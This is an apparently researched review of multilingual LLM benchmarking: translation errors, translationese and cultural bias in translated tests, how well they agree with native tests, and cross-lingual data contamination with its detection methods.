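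Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give examples of translation errors in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. A French medical question about a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts later refers to him as a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. In a Danish arithmetic problem, a distance of 2 miles becomes 3 km. In a Slovenian question, the answer choices "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" are translated with identical wording.

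To estimate how such errors affect scores, Thellmann and colleagues hired professional linguists to mark the translation errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages: Danish, Estonian, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Romanian and Slovenian. The linguists highlighted each faulty passage, named the type of error and rated it as major or minor. Four language models and a translation-quality program, xCOMET-XXL, then marked errors in the same items.

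GPT-5.2 agreed most closely with the linguists on where the errors were, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical markings. The others scored 0.13 to 0.28. But each language had only one linguist, so nobody knows how closely two professionals would have agreed. When a model disagrees with the Estonian linguist, for example, either could be wrong.

The researchers then had the automatic annotators mark a larger set of 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and compared these marks with 4,993 answers from eight open-weight models. They estimated the chance of a correct answer with a logistic regression:

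*Pr(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)*

*T* is 1 if the translation contains an error, *S* is 1 if the English original has a problem, and *E* is 1 if the model solved the item in English; each is otherwise 0. *C* adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and *σ* converts the total to a probability. Including *E* matters most, because without it a hard question with a bad translation would make the translation look worse than it was.

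A translation error was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. The estimates were somewhat smaller when xCOMET-XXL marked the errors, at 4.6 points for all items and 6.2 points for those solved in English. Problems in the English originals had a weaker and less certain effect.

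Thellmann and colleagues stress that these are associations. The annotation behind them is also noisy. On the 225 shared items, the automatic annotators agreed only slightly more than chance about whether an item contained any error. If their mistakes were random, the true drop would be larger than the measured one. But annotators may also mark more errors in long and difficult items, where models fail for other reasons, and this would exaggerate the measured drop. Different annotators' estimates are similar enough to suggest that the effect is real, though its exact size remains unclear.

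Two rough estimates suggest that translation errors account for between a tenth and a third of the gap in EU20. The eight models answered 73% of the items correctly in English and 59% in translation, a 14-point gap. GPT-5.2 found errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers. Multiplying that share by the 6.8-point drop estimated from its annotations gives 4.3 points, or nearly a third of the gap. Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict each model's score without translation errors. The predicted scores were only 1 to 4.6 points higher, depending on the annotator and the model. Translation errors explain much less of the gap here than for GPT-5 on MGSM, perhaps because the eight models are weaker and the tests harder.

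Thellmann and colleagues report that the ranking of the models barely changes when they remove the predicted effect of translation errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their equation has a single *β₁* for all eight models, so they assume that an error hurts every model about equally. Subtracting nearly the same penalty from every model will rarely change their order. The MGSM results, which don't depend on this equation, are better evidence because correcting the French questions raised the scores of 11 models by similar amounts. But even if better translation leaves the order unchanged, a translated test may not rank models as a local one would, and in *Gold vs. Translation* the two sometimes disagreed considerably.

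### Empty answers and mismatched examples

Translated tests can have missing content as well as bad wording. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked whether the EU20 files were complete and matched the English ones. The answer keys matched in every language, but 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions had empty answer options in at least one language, probably because DeepL had trouble translating options that are only sentence fragments. Across all 20 languages, about one in 200 translated HellaSwag questions had missing content, so this fault alone could change an average score by only about half a percentage point.

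A mismatch in the worked examples may matter more. Test-makers often place a few solved questions before the real one to show the model what to do. ARC has an easy part and a challenge part. In English, the examples came from the same part as the question, while in the other languages they came from a mixture of the two. The English and Estonian versions of ARC therefore differ in their worked examples as well as in language. Thellmann and colleagues say this may limit comparisons with English but do not estimate by how much.

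The example questions in prompts for the translated versions of HellaSwag came from the test set, so a prompt could occasionally include the answer to the question being tested. The chance of this is about one in a thousand, and Thellmann and colleagues calculate that it could raise a score by at most 0.08 points.

Translation quality varied far more between benchmarks than between languages. Three language models marked translation errors, and an item counted as clean if at least two of them marked none. The share of clean items was 73% for ARC, 66% for MMLU, 57% for GSM8K and 19% for HellaSwag. Longer texts tended to get lower quality estimates, and HellaSwag has the longest texts. A poor HellaSwag score in another language is therefore weaker evidence about a model than a poor ARC score.

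Still, translation quality differed noticeably between languages. On xCOMET-XXL's scale from 0 to 1, the typical translation scored 0.87 or 0.88 in German, Danish and Swedish, but 0.75 in Latvian. A model that does worse in Latvian than in German may be weaker in Latvian, but it was also tested on worse translations. The two causes tend to occur together because translation software is also trained on data, and usually has less of it for the languages in which models are weak.

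### Telugu, Icelandic and the languages of India

Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in recent French and Telugu test sets, which they examined by hand and corrected for *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. In both languages, some models' scores changed by almost 10% after the corrections. French has far more digital text than Telugu, so errors of this size also occur in languages that test-makers know well. They argue that researchers should revisit test sets and publish numbered versions of them, as software developers do.

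*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that the quality of Icelandic benchmarks depended clearly on whether people had written, translated or checked them. A version of the WinoGrande reasoning test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland compared well with machine-translated tests. So did IcelandicQA, whose questions were generated by a language model and then corrected by people, although some errors remained. Another Icelandic test had a different problem, because its creators had built it for document search and others later turned it into a benchmark without preparing the question-and-answer pairs for that use.

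Tests for Indian languages show that bad scoring can affect more than arithmetic benchmarks. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of MILU, a knowledge test, and IndicIFEval, a test of following instructions. In IndicIFEval the errors were in the programs that check whether a reply obeys an instruction, so the auditors could repair them without discarding any questions. Cleaning the data changed accuracy in proportion to the number of errors in each language's set. Uneven editing can therefore create a gap between two Indian languages. The auditors also warn that a benchmark can have every field filled in and still contain unanswerable questions or faulty checking programs, which a structural check like the one on EU20 would miss.

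### Latvian and Giriama

All the studies above compare flawed tests with corrected ones in languages that translation software can handle. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) included one it could not handle, Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers on the Kenyan coast. The study tested six models on 112 random MMLU questions in English, Latvian and Giriama. A free online service translated the questions into Latvian, and a fluent speaker corrected the result. The researchers gave up on automatic translation for Giriama because the software kept mistaking the language for Swahili, so a native speaker translated the questions instead.

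On average, the models scored 83.6% in English, 71.3% on the raw Latvian translation, 74.3% on the corrected Latvian and 47.6% in Giriama. Correcting the Latvian removed 3.0 points of the 12.3-point gap with English, or about a quarter. This falls within the range estimated for EU20, although the change was not statistically significant on so few questions. Etori and colleagues suggest that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian. The six models ranked in the same order on both Latvian versions, which gives this some support but does not make the Latvian scores comparable with the English ones.

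One of their examples shows that software can translate every word correctly and still produce a bad item. The question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed, according to an English nursery rhyme, and the correct choice is "blue". The software gave this as *zils*, the dictionary form, and the editor changed it to *zilu* to agree with the Latvian word for "ocean" in the question. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns of such errors when software translates text without its context, particularly in languages with less data. Correcting the grammar doesn't help a reader who has never heard the rhyme.

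A larger version of the study, by Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025), used 500 questions and eight models. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, while Mistral Large scored 80.0%, 49.3% and 35.6%. Guessing among four choices gives about 25%, so Mistral Large was not far above chance in Giriama. Some errors remained in the Latvian after a native speaker had corrected it. For example, the choice "Not wrong, wrong" had become "Not wrong, Not wrong", much as in the Slovenian version of EU20. Such mistranslations affected 6% of the questions and widened the gap between English and Latvian by 2% (presumably percentage points).

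How the models had to answer also changed the size of the gap. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could reason step by step before choosing, its score rose from 70.3% to 79.9% in Latvian and from 51.4% to 61.8% in Giriama, but only from 84.0% to 85.4% in English. Etori and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these runs also included worked examples, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Still, this model evidently looks worse in Latvian and Giriama, relative to English, when it has to answer immediately.

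The 36-point average gap between English and Giriama in the smaller study is three times the gap on uncorrected Latvian. Machine translation cannot have caused it, because one person translated the questions, and the marking only had to recognise the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The human translation could still explain part of the gap. The researchers had no measure of how far a second translator would have agreed with the first. Many MMLU questions also use terms such as "neurotransmitter", for which Giriama may have no established word, in which case the translator had to borrow or invent one. Giving a sample of the questions to educated Giriama speakers would show how many a person can understand and answer, and so how much of the gap comes from the models.

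## Does a translated test measure the same thing as a native one?

An English benchmark may still differ from a native Hindi benchmark, one originally written in Hindi, even if it is translated without mistakes and the scoring program accepts every correct Hindi answer. Its wording may be typical of translated text but unusual in ordinary Hindi, which linguists call translationese. Its content also still reflects the place where it was written, so an American law exam translated into Hindi still tests American law.

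The difference in wording can be slight. A literal Hindi version of the question about 250 desks might end *ऑर्डर की लागत कितनी है?* ("how much is the cost of the order?"), which is correct but stiff. A shopkeeper would more likely say *कुल कितना हुआ?* ("how much did it come to?"). The stiff version might confuse a model, or it might be easier for one that learned much of its Hindi from translated text, so translationese could lower or raise a score.

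### Shortcuts in translated wording

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that even professional translation can change scores. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual multilingual test, XNLI, began as pairs of English sentences. Professional translators translated the premises and hypotheses independently of each other.

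In an invented example, the premise is *The school bought 250 desks last week* and the hypothesis is *The school bought desks*. A Hindi translator who sees only the premise may write *डेस्क*, the English loanword, while one who sees only the hypothesis may write *मेज़*, which can mean a desk or a table. Both choices are acceptable, but the two Hindi sentences no longer share the word. Models of that period had learned a shortcut from their training data, treating a hypothesis as more likely to follow from its premise if the two shared many words. When translation removes shared words, a model that relies on this shortcut does worse, although the reasoning required is the same.

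To measure the effect, Artetxe and colleagues trained a multilingual model, XLM-R, on English examples and, separately, on machine-translated versions of them. These versions were either in Spanish or Finnish, or had been translated back into English from one of those languages. Average accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages rose from 81.0% with the original English to about 83% with the translated versions. Training on Finnish translations raised the Hindi score from 77.7% to 80.4%, although Finnish examples are unlikely to have taught the model much Hindi.

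The model might have become better at inference, or only better suited to translated text. To find out, the researchers collected premises from Spanish websites, asked native speakers to write hypotheses for them, and paid professionals to translate the resulting 2,490 pairs into English. Training on translated text brought no clear gain on the original Spanish, where XLM-R scored 81.0% after training on ordinary English and between 80.8% and 81.4% after training on translated text. On the English translation of the same pairs, training on translated text raised the score by about one point.

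A further experiment with the English model RoBERTa suggests what had changed. Training it on English that had been translated into Finnish and back raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on a test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, but lowered its accuracy on antonyms from 72.9% to 56.6%. A model could therefore score higher on translated XNLI while understanding some word meanings less well.

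These results are now mainly of historical interest, for two reasons. The models had trained on many examples of this one task and had learned its quirks, whereas people usually test today's chatbots without such training. The fault also came from translating parts of an item separately, which Artetxe and colleagues distinguish from translationese in general. Test-makers can avoid it by translating the whole item at once, as *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* does for its benchmark suite.

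### Traces of English in Chinese tests

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, looked for the opposite fault in newer models. They suspected that Chinese translations keep traces of English that help a model answer and so inflate its score. Ideally, they would have compared each translated question with a version that a Chinese author had phrased naturally. No such versions exist, so they tried several substitutes, using samples from Belebele and from MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU.

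They first used software to translate the Chinese questions back into English. If the original English contained cues that were lost in translation, models should do worse on the back-translated version. Three OpenAI models scored 2.2 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4. Without one model whose replies often contained no readable answer, the difference was 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. Translation also introduces errors, so these figures probably overstate the effect of losing those cues.

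Lin and colleagues compared 228 translated MMLU questions with 545 native Chinese ones from INCLUDE, a collection of regional exam questions in 44 languages. The OpenAI models did about equally well on both sets. Two Chinese models scored lower on the translated questions, DeepSeek by 7.8 points and Qwen-max by 12.5. A third, GLM-4.5, scored 4.0 points higher on them, but that difference may be due to chance. The two sets cover different subjects, so the Chinese models may simply know the material in Chinese exams better.

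In the most direct comparison, DeepSeek rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the answer options. The average score for five models rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. If traces of English had been inflating scores, the more natural wording should have lowered them.

Lin and colleagues give more weight to how the effect of the rewriting differed between groups of questions. It raised scores by 10.3 points on questions that all three OpenAI models had solved in English but at least one had missed in Chinese, and lowered them by 1.5 points on questions that all three had solved in both languages. Chance could produce much of this pattern. Models often answer differently when a prompt changes slightly, so they will tend to do better on a second attempt at questions chosen because a model failed them.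 On questions that all three models had solved, their scores could fall but not rise.

Because of a programming mistake in the same project, the rewritten questions at first labelled every answer option twice ("A. A. text"), and the results seemed to show that OpenAI and Chinese models responded differently to natural wording. The difference vanished when the researchers fixed the labels. They concluded that nobody can correct for translationese by subtracting a standard number of points from a translated test. However, they studied only Chinese, and the effect may be larger in languages where models learn mostly from translations. The training corpus in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* covers 22 Indian languages and consists entirely of machine translations from English. If a model learned Hindi from such text, a translated test might well resemble its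 training data more closely than a native test would.

### Facts and norms from elsewhere

The evidence about content is clearer. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 English questions from MMLU, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them chose the same label.

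By this standard, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of those with a single regional label, 64.5% were labelled North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those with a single cultural label, 86.5% were labelled Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. In the humanities, 68% of the questions were culturally sensitive, compared with only about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. A translated physics test therefore has far less American content than a translated history test.

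Norms cause a subtler problem than facts. The instructions for one MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, are to apply "moral standards in the US". The answer key remains correct in Hindi because the question specifies US standards. But a high score shows that the model can apply American norms to questions in Hindi, which is only weak evidence of how well it can apply Hindi speakers' norms.

The label is broad, though. To reproduce it automatically for *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues had to tell a language model to count inches and Fahrenheit as signs of North America, and terms such as "consequentialism" as Western culture, even though philosophy students in Delhi learn about consequentialism too. The 28% is better read as the share of questions with some tie to a place or culture, not the share that would be unfair outside the West.

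Regional details can affect scores even on arithmetic problems. Tomar and colleagues, cited in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, adapted GSM8K problems to different regions while keeping the mathematics the same, and models' scores differed consistently between the original and adapted versions. Changing dollars to rupees in the desk question might therefore affect a score, even though the multiplication is identical.

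Singh and colleagues also found that models rank differently on culturally sensitive questions. They ranked 14 models on these questions and on the remaining ones, then compared each ranking with the ranking on the whole annotated sample. Averaged across languages, the ranking on culturally sensitive questions differed by 5.7 rank changes and the ranking on the remaining questions by 3.4. Part of this gap would be expected even if cultural sensitivity had no effect. The remaining questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking cannot differ much from the overall one, and the sensitive group is small enough for chance to affect its ranking more.

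### Do translated and native tests rank models alike?

For someone choosing a model, American content would matter little if a translated test and a native test put the candidates in the same order. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues checked this with 29 models and seven pairs of tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. One test in each pair was MMLU in DeepL's translation. The other was native:

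- Skolprov, from Sweden's university entrance exam and its licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists
- Exam-ET, from Estonian school exams
- the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE
- NRK-Quiz, from the quizzes of Norway's public broadcaster
- DanishCitizenTest, from Denmark's citizenship and residence exams
- SwedishFacts, on people and events in Sweden, the only one that isn't multiple-choice

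To calculate Kendall's tau, one compares every possible pair of models, of which 29 models form 406. Let *C* be the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*

Thellmann and colleagues used the tau-b version, which adjusts the denominator for ties. Ignoring ties, the 0.89 for Skolprov means that about 22 of the 406 pairs change order, compared with about 100 for SwedishFacts.

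High agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Large models tend to beat small ones on almost any test, so two tests may agree because both reflect general strength, even if they have little else in common. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once one knows how large a model is and how well it reads the language. They fitted two equations for each pair of tests:

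*N = a + b₁·log(size) + b₂·R*

*N = a + b₁·log(size) + b₂·R + b₃·T*

*N* is a model's score on the native test, *R* its score on the Belebele reading test in the same language, and *T* its score on translated MMLU. Each equation has its own fitted coefficients. *R²* is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation explains, and the translated test's contribution is the increase in *R²* from the first equation to the second.

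| Native test | Tau-b | *R²* from size and reading | Added by translated MMLU (95% interval) | Share of the remainder explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.89 | .856 | .128 (.038 to .253) | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | .890 | .076 (.021 to .148) | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.85 | .934 | .041 (.009 to .087) | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.88 | .954 | .024 (.010 to .044) | 53% | Robust |
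| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | .818 | .059 (.000 to .199) | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.82 | .951 | .009 (.000 to .027) | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | .353 | .035 (.000 to .163) | 5% | Null |

The fifth column is the square of the partial correlation that Thellmann and colleagues report. It shows the share of the variance left unexplained by size and reading that the translated score explains. This makes the rows easier to compare, because the added *R²* cannot be large where the first equation already explains nearly everything. For the Estonian exams, for example, the added *R²* of .024 is about half of the variance that the first equation left unexplained.

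A result counts as robust if it passes three checks. The improvement must be statistically significant, the interval for *b₃* from repeatedly resampling the 29 models must exclude zero, and *b₃* must stay positive and significant whichever one of the 17 model families the researchers leave out. Marginal results are significant with all 29 models but fail at least one of the other checks. The Danish result, for instance, loses significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models.

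The second analysis was needed because a high tau alone doesn't show that translated MMLU is a good substitute for a native test. The Danish test has a tau of 0.82, but most of that agreement comes from model size and reading ability. For Skolprov, the translated score explains nearly all of the differences that remain after accounting for those two factors. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for health professions and 125 from a mathematics and physics test, subjects that MMLU also covers.

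Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is a better substitute for a native one the more their content overlaps. The share of local questions alone doesn't determine how good a substitute it is. They automatically labelled 86% of the NRK-Quiz questions as culturally sensitive, yet the result for that test is robust. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has far fewer such questions than the Lithuanian part but a weaker result, perhaps because it has only 224 questions.

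For SwedishFacts, the improvement is not significant (p = .242). Even if the translated score added nothing, an improvement at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such studies. With only 29 models, a modest relationship could still go undetected. It is also unclear why SwedishFacts differs. General ability may not predict knowledge of Swedish people and events, or the written answers may require other skills and be harder to mark. Asking the same questions in multiple-choice form would help separate these explanations.

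When Thellmann and colleagues added the English MMLU score to both equations, translated MMLU still improved the prediction for every native test except SwedishFacts. This suggests that the translated scores reflect more than how well each model performs on MMLU in English.

Another result from the study seems to conflict with the ranking changes in *Global MMLU*. Thellmann and colleagues took equal numbers of culturally sensitive and other questions from translated MMLU and found that the two sets ranked models almost identically in every language, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94. The range of model sizes probably explains much of this agreement. Their models have from under half a billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a few American questions will rarely put a tiny model above a huge one. *Global MMLU* compared 14 leading models, whose scores may be closer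 together, so their order could change more easily.

### Why this leaves low-resource languages open

All five languages are spoken in wealthy European countries with national exams, and translation software handles them reasonably well. Their speakers also share a good deal of Western culture with the Americans who shaped MMLU. A native test for Giriama speakers in Kenya might overlap much less with MMLU. Where models barely read the language, many of their scores will also be close to what guessing would produce, so chance will decide more of the ranking.

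Another problem is that the method needs a good native test to compare the translation with, and most low-resource languages don't have one. Researchers can therefore check translated tests only in languages that already have good native ones, where translations are least needed. Thellmann and colleagues call for studies of less closely related languages with less data.

Their analysis also covers only model rankings and score prediction within one language. Translated MMLU could predict every Skolprov score perfectly and still give scores 15 points higher or lower. MultiLoKo, a benchmark by Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), provides more relevant evidence on differences in level. It has locally sourced questions in 31 languages, along with human and machine translations. According to Thellmann and colleagues, scores on local and translated questions differ by more than 20 points for some combinations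 of model and language. A model that scores 70 on a translated test may therefore score very differently on local questions.

### Which tests agree with users?

A native test may also be a poor standard if its questions matter little to users. Wu and colleagues used people's preferences as the standard instead. They compared benchmark rankings of 30 models with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between pairs of replies. They did this for Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and measured agreement with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

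Wu and colleagues compared how well Chinese benchmarks match local judgement. The native exam benchmark CMMLU reached 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a Google translation of MMLU and 0.49 for the Chinese version in Global MMLU. They take this as evidence that localised benchmarks match local judgement better than translated ones.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one native test in one language. With 30 models, CMMLU's correlation of 0.68 has a rough 95% interval of 0.4 to 0.8, which includes both figures for translated MMLU. The translated versions of ARC, a school science test, and MGSM, an arithmetic test, had higher correlations in Chinese than CMMLU, at 0.82 and 0.86. A test's subject therefore seems to matter at least as much as where its questions come from.

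MGSM agreed well with Chatbot Arena despite its faulty questions, perhaps because they lowered every model's score by about the same amount. People on Chatbot Arena vote for style and helpfulness as well as knowledge, so a test could measure knowledge of Chinese history very well and still agree poorly with their votes.

### Native tests have faults too

Writing or collecting questions in the language being tested avoids translationese, but the questions may still be unanswerable. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* found thousands of faulty items in MILU, whose questions come from Indian exams. It removed 2,234 questions because the text was incomplete and another 480 because a figure or passage was missing. Some answer choices referred to numbered statements that the question didn't contain.

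They also found more than 1,000 items with translation defects, of which they removed 525 and repaired 482. A test labelled "native" can therefore contain translated material, including bad translations. Three models each scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version, MILU-1.5. Gains this similar would rarely change which model ranks first, but they mean that every published MILU score slightly understates what models know.

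The other benchmark in the audit, IndicIFEval, has both native and translated prompts, and the auditors flagged more items in the native part. Its faults lie in the programs that check whether a reply follows an instruction. Many of these faults come from assumptions that hold only for English, so writing the prompt in Hindi doesn't fix them. One program is meant to count how often a given letter appears, but it replaces any character outside the basic English set with a random Latin letter. If the instruction is to use *क* at least five times, the program counts something else, and the score still looks normal.

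Native tests also can't be compared question by question across languages. If a model scores 80 on a Swedish entrance exam and 70 on an Indian one, the Indian exam may just be harder. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for translation on these grounds in *MMLU-ProX*, a benchmark with the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% in English and 71.9% in Swahili, and researchers can see which questions it solved in one language and missed in the other.

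Using the same questions in every language helps only if the translations are equally good. Xuan and colleagues criticise Global MMLU for combining professional, volunteer and machine translation, because the differences in quality are hard to measure. They used a single process for their own translations, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated and revised each question and other models checked it. Professional translators then rated samples in 15 languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, accuracy averaged 4.70 in Chinese but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Xuan and colleagues regard all of these ratings as good, but the lowest are still for languages in which models have little data.

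### Choosing a test for the claim

A translated test is better than a native one for supporting the claim that a model does arithmetic or physics worse in Hindi than in English. It keeps the task the same, and little in these subjects depends on place. Bilingual readers still have to check the translation and make the wording as natural as they can. Two native tests, one in each language, cannot support this claim unless someone first shows that they are equally hard.

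Testing whether a model knows what people in India need to know requires native questions, because translation cannot add Indian law or local customs to a test that lacks them. The same applies to tests of social bias, although translators can adapt some of these. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* gives the example of BharatBBQ, which keeps the structure of the American test BBQ but replaces its social categories and situations with Indian ones.

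Either a translated or a native test may be enough to show only that one model beats another in Hindi. The Skolprov results suggest that a translated test is a reasonable substitute when it covers the subjects users care about. For local facts, the low agreement on SwedishFacts is reason enough to use a native test, even though the cause of the low agreement is uncertain.

Translating native questions into English can help show whether a model lacks local knowledge or can't use it in the local language. Suppose a model fails a question about a Swedish politician in Swedish. If it also fails the English translation, it probably doesn't know the fact. If it answers correctly in English, it knows the fact but cannot use it in Swedish. A translated American test cannot make this distinction for Swedish facts, because it has no questions about them.

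## Do scores outside English reflect ability or exposure to the test?

Even a well-translated and correctly marked test overstates a model's ability if the model was trained on the questions. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where most benchmarks are public, so test questions can get in by accident. This contamination can also cross languages. A model trained on the English question about 250 desks may reproduce the answer, 150,000, when given the Hindi version. Searching the training data for the Hindi sentence would not reveal this.

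### How a leak crosses languages

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training on translated test questions can raise a model's score on the English originals. They translated three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages, trained two open-weight models on one translation at a time, and tested them in English. Llama 3 8B's English score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish questions, but only to 65.3% after training on the German ones. On MathQA, a mathematics test, training on the French questions raised its English score from 42.0% to 95.1%.

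Detectors that look for memorised wording missed nearly all of this contamination. One checks how closely a model can reproduce a question's answer options. On MMLU, the original Llama scored 10% on this check, and a version trained on the English questions scored 73%. The versions trained on translations scored only 2 to 5%, so they appeared less contaminated than the original model.

Yao and colleagues therefore replaced each question's wrong options with correct answers from other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, because the new options are mostly off topic. The clean Llama rose to 90.1%, but the one trained on Spanish fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, apparently because all the options had been correct answers in its training data. The method is less useful for weak models. It flagged the small model Phi-2 because its score barely rose, from 23.8%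 to 25.0%. Both scores are near chance, so Phi-2 may simply have been unable to do the test. A model that reads Twi badly could look contaminated for the same reason.

These experiments mainly show leaks from translated tests to the English original. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite them as evidence of leaks from English to other languages, which matter more for a Hindi score but have less support. When Yao and colleagues tested their contaminated models on several language versions of MMLU, the model trained on English had the second-lowest average. However, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) cites work by Srivastava and colleagues in which models recalled memorised English content when prompted in other languages, including some with less data. A leak from English to Hindi is therefore plausible, but its usual size is unknown.

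Abbas and colleagues also trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions. All four improved on the English test, Mistral 7B from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. The study had no comparison group trained on Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the improvement may come from practice with exam questions in general rather than from seeing the test's own questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, so memorising the test should help less.

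Contamination can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Bloomz, a model trained on the translation benchmark FLORES. It used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference, from 0 to 100. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES sentences into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, it scored close to zero from English into those three languages. FLORES contains the same sentences in every language, so a model that has memorised the Tamil version can produce it from many source languages, even when the source is paraphrased.

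### How the Microsoft audit looked for leaks

Uppadhyay and colleagues used two detection methods on seven open-weight models. One is STAMP, which Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, designed for people who are about to publish a text or a test:

1. A language model rewrites each item several times. Each version carries a different watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words.
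2. The test-makers publish one version and keep the others private.
3. They later measure a model's perplexity on every version, meaning how unpredictable the model finds the text.
4. For each item, they subtract the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the public one.
5. They test whether these differences are below zero on average.

If *d̄* is the average difference, *s* the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of items, the test statistic is

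*t = d̄ / (s / √n)*

A clearly negative *t* means that the model predicts the public wording better than equivalent wordings it cannot have seen, which suggests that it trained on the public version.

The researchers had to change this procedure for the audit because its benchmarks were already public. They used a large Qwen model to write nine paraphrases of each item, compared the paraphrases with the original, and flagged a model-language pair if the result was significant at p < 0.05.

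The other method is the Data Contamination Quiz, introduced by Golchin and Surdeanu in *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023). In the audit it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 makes four copies of an item, replacing some words in each with synonyms.
2. The tested model sees the four copies and the option "none of these", and tries to pick the original. Because the original is absent, its choices show which positions it favours.
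3. The researchers put the original in a position that the model rarely chose, and ask again.
4. If the model now picks the original, this counts as recognition.

The researchers ran this quiz on 100 items from each of 85 combinations of dataset and language. Random guessing among the five options would be correct 20% of the time.

| Dataset | Pairs that STAMP flagged | Average quiz recognition |
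|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 45.5% (35 of 77) | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 21.0% (26 of 124) | 18.4% |
| IndicParam (knowledge) | 4.3% (3 of 69) | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | 2.0% (2 of 98) | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | 1.7% (5 of 292) | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 1.2% (15 of 1,252) | Not tested |
| INCLUDE | 1.0% (3 of 308) | 18.8% |
| MILU | 0.0% (0 of 77) | 21.7% |

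Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older and better-known datasets are more likely to have leaked. Both methods point to PAWS-X and MGSM, which date from 2019 and 2022. But the low figures are weak evidence that the newer datasets are clean. At p < 0.05, a well-calibrated test should flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance, or about 63 pairs for FLORES. STAMP flagged only 15, so it seems biased towards classifying data as clean.

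Rastogi and colleagues suggest this is because language models tend to prefer machine-written text to human writing, which can make the paraphrases look more familiar than the original and hide a leak. They therefore reject comparisons between human originals and machine paraphrases, and say that STAMP cannot be used on text that is already public. Watermarking makes text less predictable, so any watermark in the paraphrases would have the opposite effect and could cause false alarms. All three flags for IndicParam may be false alarms because the flagged models were released before the dataset, although its questions could have been online earlier.

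Methods for detecting contamination can give very different results on FLORES. Older methods based on text overlap flagged all seven models they examined. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the contrast with STAMP to what the methods measure, but the methods also count contamination differently. The older methods gave one result per model, so a model that had memorised FLORES in a few languages could count as contaminated, while STAMP might flag it in only those few of the 204 languages. The two sets of models also share only Llama 3.1 8B.

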